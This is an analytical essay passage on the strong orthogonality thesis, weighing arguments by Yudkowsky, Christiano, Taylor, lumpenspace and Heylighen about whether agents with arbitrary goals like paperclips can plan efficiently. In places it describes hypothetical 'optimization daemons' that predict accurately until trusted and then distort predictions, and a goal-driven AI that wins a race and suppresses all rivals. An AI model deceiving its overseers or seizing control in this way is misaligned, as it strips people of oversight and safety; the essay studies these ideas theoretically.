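On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have to estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce and search for plans that produce many. We would also keep growing and eating food. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same problems, and the solutions don't depend on why anyone wants paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that it could make paperclips at least as well as we would. He would be wrong if, for example, such an agent had to be stupid in some way to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless.

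The argument suggests a way to build a robot that patrols as an end in itself. If a robot patrols well to earn tokens, its program must contain some routine that finds good patrols. A designer could copy that routine into a new robot and let it choose the robot's actions directly. The new robot would need hardly any extra computing time. This method fails if the routine can't be separated from the rest of the program, or if it works properly only in a robot whose goal is to earn tokens.

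Some critics expect an agent that wants resources for their own sake to be better at getting them than one that wants them to make paperclips. Yudkowsky replies that any complex plan is a long chain of means and ends. A paperclip maximiser might lay rails to carry titanium, use the titanium to build space probes, and send the probes to find matter. Both this agent and one that only wants to hoard the matter have to avoid spoiling later stages of the plan at every step. Most of the thinking goes into the rails and the probes, so a different final goal adds little work.

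This is a claim about running time, and it is plausible as long as the agent rarely has to check its steps against the final goal. Some goals may need more checking. For example, an agent that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives might have to make sure that none of its own computations were suffering. If this took 5% more computation, the agent would be 5% slower, even if it was willing to do the checks. Yudkowsky argues that it would be willing, because helpers that used less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it.

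Arbital tests its more general arguments by asking whether they would equally support the existence of capable minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from the number of possible minds does badly on this test. If minds can differ in a million bits, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and some may well want paperclips. By the same reasoning, some may be bad at arithmetic. To a sceptic, the argument therefore supports only a very weak claim about existence. A commenter on Arbital compared it to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. The argument about means and ends does better, because a false belief about arithmetic would spoil an agent's plans, whereas wanting paperclips would not.

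Yudkowsky also points to designs whose utility function can be chosen freely. The simplest are formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and use enormous amounts of computing power. By early 2017, researchers had also described agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals stable, with computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If that means 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> steps for size n, size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 10 takes about 10<sup>308</sup>. Anyone who thinks that all AIs will end up protecting sentient life therefore has to explain why researchers could make such designs efficient for that goal but never for making paperclips.

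Christiano agrees that goals and planning ability are probably orthogonal for agents with unlimited computation, but points out that this implies nothing about efficiency. To refute the strong thesis on efficiency, a critic needs to find a shortcut available only to agents with certain final goals, because a robot paid to do the task can use any shortcut that comes from the task itself.

### Where extra costs might come from

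Christiano suggests three reasons why pursuing some goals might take more running time or other resources than pursuing others. One is that a powerful agent may contain many processes, some of which may become good at spreading through the system without contributing to its goal, and the agent would have to keep suppressing them. An agent that only wanted to reproduce and expand its influence might need less effort for this, because it could let competition among these processes reshape its character. Yudkowsky's point about long plans answers part of this, since any agent that builds space probes has to keep its parts working together. But an agent that doesn't mind how it changes has less to protect, and nobody knows how much effort that would save.

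Another possibility is that the most useful learning algorithms optimise their own inputs, such as a reward signal. Redirecting them towards real paperclips might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources. The recipe for turning a robot paid in tokens into one that values patrolling for its own sake would then require significant resources, because the routine that finds good patrols might depend on the tokens. Arbital reports a related worry of Christiano's, that only some goals may be stable in powerful agents with limited computation. Such an agent might be able to supervise only goals about sensory data well enough when it retrains its own parts.

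Goals may also have to be present at every level of an agent's organisation. A large system can't refer every small step to one central utility function, so its parts need some description of what to aim for. Christiano imagines a system that devotes 0.0000001% of its storage to its goal. At that ratio, a part with its own copy of the goal needs at least 125 gigabytes of storage if the goal takes 1,000 bits to state, and 125 terabytes if it takes a million. The system could give smaller parts an indirect description, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that may be longer than the simplest goals. Agents with complex goals would therefore have to do slightly more work. Much of this extra work seems to come from the goal itself, however, because a robot with a simple goal would also have to tell its parts what to do if it were paid to pursue a complex one.

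Christiano expects that if orthogonality fails, it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, which would be bad news for people who want to build a friendly AI. He offers his three suggestions only as examples, and says he wouldn't be especially confident in the strong thesis even without a counterexample in mind.

### How much inefficiency would matter?

Yudkowsky's test requires a paperclip maximiser to be about 95% as efficient as any rival with equal resources. The rival can have whatever final goal lets it think most efficiently, and is imagined to make paperclips because aliens pay it to. If redirecting sensory optimisation always used up 3% of an agent's resources, the paperclip maximiser would pass this test but fail Christiano's stricter one, which requires the efficiency gap to shrink towards zero. Christiano would call the thesis very likely if it required only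 50% efficiency, but he considered 99% confidence much too high even then.

He thought a 5% deficit would be regrettable but far from catastrophic, and illustrated this with a toy race. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck matters a lot: about two-thirds of the time, a project's productivity ends up between half and twice its typical value. If the two projects' luck is independent and one is typically 5% less productive, its chance of winning is

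$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)\approx 0.48$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The deficit matters more when luck matters less. If luck typically changed productivity by only 10%, the weaker project would win about 35% of the time. Christiano adds that the disadvantage grows if the race lasts long enough for luck to average out. For example, if the race had 100 stages with fresh luck in each, and progress multiplied from stage to stage, the weaker project's chance would fall to about 30%.

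Christiano was more concerned that people would misjudge the size of the loss. Someone might argue that an approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. He therefore preferred to aim for a gap that shrinks to zero, unless that turned out to be impossible.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor rejects both the strong thesis and the "diagonality thesis" that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. According to Taylor's obliqueness thesis, agents usually don't divide neatly into values that stay the same as intelligence increases and beliefs that converge. Some parts of an agent change as it becomes more intelligent but don't converge. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean independence. One reader guessed 60 degrees, but Taylor admits that it isn't clear what this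 number measures.

Besides the arguments from belief–value duality, ontology and logical induction, Taylor relies on a particular reading of the strong thesis. On this reading, the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. If P is the planner and K is the length of the shortest program, then

$$K(P,U)\approx K(P)+K(U)+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is easy to prove as an upper limit. If the planner P takes U as an input, a designer can write the two programs one after the other, each with its end marked, and add a few lines that pass U to P.

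The combined program can also be much shorter than the sum, because a goal may reuse parts of the planner. Taylor's example is an agent that understands the world by finding analogies with algebraic structures, and so can describe a goal about such structures briefly. If the goal takes 1,000 bits on its own but only 200 once the planner is available, the agent is 800 bits shorter than the formula predicts. Taylor counts this against the strong thesis because it makes some combinations of intelligence and goals more natural than others. But the thesis only denies extra difficulty, and a shorter description of one goal doesn't make any other goal harder. The shorter description does affect likelihood. If each extra bit halved an agent's chance of arising, this agent would be 2<sup>800</sup> times as likely as one with the same planner and an equally long goal that shared nothing with the planner.

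None of this limits running time. The corridor robot's loop through every plan is a few lines long and accepts any utility function. With 20 steps it has to examine 3.5 billion plans, and with 100 steps about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, although the program is hardly any longer. Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube barely increase K either, because a short program can generate them if it has enough time. A planner can therefore meet the limit on length for every goal and still be too slow to use. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is closer to

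$$T_{\text{want}}(U)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{paid}}(U)$$

where T is the time that the best agent of each kind needs to reach a given level of success with the same memory. Yudkowsky's test allows an ε of about 0.05, and Christiano's requires ε to approach zero. Nobody has proved either version for realistic agents.

One objection in the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* is that some combinations of goal and intelligence can't exist, because some goals don't fit into a world model that is too simple. Taylor similarly remarks that animals without a certain brain complexity tend not to be social, and so are unlikely to have the values of social animals. This is a problem for the claim that every goal can go with every level of intelligence, and Bostrom already makes an exception for it. The objection doesn't refute the strong thesis, because a robot too simple to represent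 friendship couldn't pursue it for pay either.

### Ideal agents and hidden ones

Taylor also argues that, because exact maximisation of expected utility is intractable in complex environments, unintelligent agents will be far from this ideal. Intelligent agents will tend to approach it because incoherent preferences lead to losses. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each exchange until it has the item it started with and less money. Taylor concludes that coherent values fit awkwardly with low intelligence, and incoherent values with high intelligence.

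The first combination is a problem only if an agent's values are whatever best describes its choices. The corridor robot that can examine only 1,000 plans has a coherent utility function in its program, even if its choices look confused. The second combination is a more serious problem, because circular preferences may limit how capable an agent can become. But pressure towards coherence doesn't favour one coherent goal over another, so it is no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to be slower than an agent paid to make paperclips.

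Another argument concerns what Taylor calls optimization daemons, parts of an agent that take it over to pursue their own goals. Suppose an agent forms its beliefs by searching through a huge number of programs and trusting those that predict best. One of these programs might itself be an intelligent agent, which could predict accurately until the larger agent relied on it and then distort its predictions to get what it wanted. Similarly, a trader in a logical inductor might manipulate prices to get a copy of itself created in the outside world. In such cases, the search for good beliefs introduces new values, even though the designer specified beliefs and values separately. Taylor infers that if there is a workable way to separate the two, it will look quite different from the obvious one.

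A hostile program among the robot's beliefs could be disastrous for a designer, but it would threaten a robot that patrols for tokens as much as one that patrols for its own sake. The threat counts against the strong thesis only if some final goals take fewer resources to defend than others, as Christiano suggested about competing processes. One reader was confident that an agent could be given a kind of immune system against such programs, though nobody has shown how many resources that would take.

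Taylor also doubts that human brains have a separate component for values. People who think more about ethics tend to notice symmetries, such as similarities between those they care about and those they don't, and change their values to match. Taylor finds it hard to see this as learning more about a fixed utility function. If Taylor is right, it is harder to say which values a friendly AI should have. But the thesis requires only that one suitable design exist for each goal, and humans needn't have such a design.

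### Would competition remove the goal?

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that lost the desire to make useless paperclips could put all its resources into surviving, and would eventually displace the AIs that still made them. The essay compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which will sooner or later fall over and never right itself.

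Suppose the AI without the overhead doubles its resources each round, and the paperclip maximiser's growth factor is 95% of that. After 100 rounds, the paperclip maximiser has about 0.6% as much as its rival. In Christiano's single race, the same 5% hardly mattered. But a paperclip maximiser that understood the competition could put off making paperclips until it had won. Its only overhead would then be storing its goal and occasionally checking its plans against that goal. If this reduced its growth factor by one part in a million, it would take about 690,000 rounds to fall to half its rival's resources.

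In the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the blogger lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but doubts that training, self-improvement and competition would produce one. Even an agent that put off making paperclips would be at some disadvantage, lumpenspace argues. It would have to keep translating between its improving understanding of physics and the human idea of a bent piece of wire, and to resist changes to its motives that would help it compete. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace concludes that agents that value intelligence for its own sake will win, but doesn't expect them to be kind to people.

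A goal of becoming more intelligent must also survive changes of ontology. One reader pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, since even mathematics can grow in many directions, so an agent with this goal has to decide which kinds of growth count. Another questioned whether selection favours intelligence, because thinking uses energy, and once it no longer opens up new resources, fast and fairly stupid replicators might beat clever ones. Others replied that intelligence also brings in resources, and that replicators with a poor strategy would lose to a mixed force that included very intelligent agents.

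Lumpenspace regards lock-in as the best objection. A paperclip maximiser might need to win only once if it could then suppress all its rivals. Lumpenspace answers that staying in control is also very hard, because the winner has to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. But the paperclip maximiser can use intelligence for all of this without valuing intelligence as a final goal. Lumpenspace also sees a contradiction in an agent that is reflective enough to win but never notices that its goal was an accident of training. A reader objected that the agent could notice this and not care, much as people know that evolution shaped their values and still hold them.

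The essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as self-modifying systems keeping arbitrary inherited goals without drifting towards gaining more options, or agents that optimise for intelligence regularly losing to agents with narrow, fixed targets. These would show which agents are likely to arise, but not how hard it would be to build a paperclip maximiser deliberately. Readers made a similar point, that the strong thesis is about using a deep understanding of intelligence to design a mind, not growing one through competition. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says people make the opposite mistake when they defend the claim that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, and then argue as if intelligence and motives were probably unrelated. This may lead them to overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

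### Values as filters

Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together and can't be separated without making an agent hopelessly slow. A bitter taste, for instance, is unpleasant and also predicts that the food may be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Values thus act as filters that select what is relevant to an animal.

Without such filters, an agent would have too many possibilities to consider. With 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, chess has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. Heuristics reduce the search, but Heylighen says most of them depend on the type of problem. He concludes that a single-minded paperclip maximiser couldn't list the possible obstacles to its plans, from rust to nesting birds, let alone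 find the best response to each.

These numbers rule out exhaustive search, but practical planners don't search exhaustively. A chess program whose only goal is to win can play superbly because it estimates which positions are promising. That estimate is a filter of the kind Heylighen describes. He replies that chess is a well-structured problem and that the real world is far less predictable. A paperclip maximiser in the real world would need many more filters, but so would an agent paid to make paperclips. Heylighen's argument is about running time, and it doesn't show that planning takes longer for an agent that wants paperclips than for one that is paid to make them.

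Heylighen also says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from their training texts. He argues that such a model, if asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production, would never suggest using people as raw material, because its training makes that idea wildly implausible. This is a claim about which goals are likely to arise from a particular kind of training. If a model's values come from its texts, a designer could change them by choosing different texts. Heylighen's view implies that the model would then lose some useful knowledge as well, but we can't work out how much from his argument.
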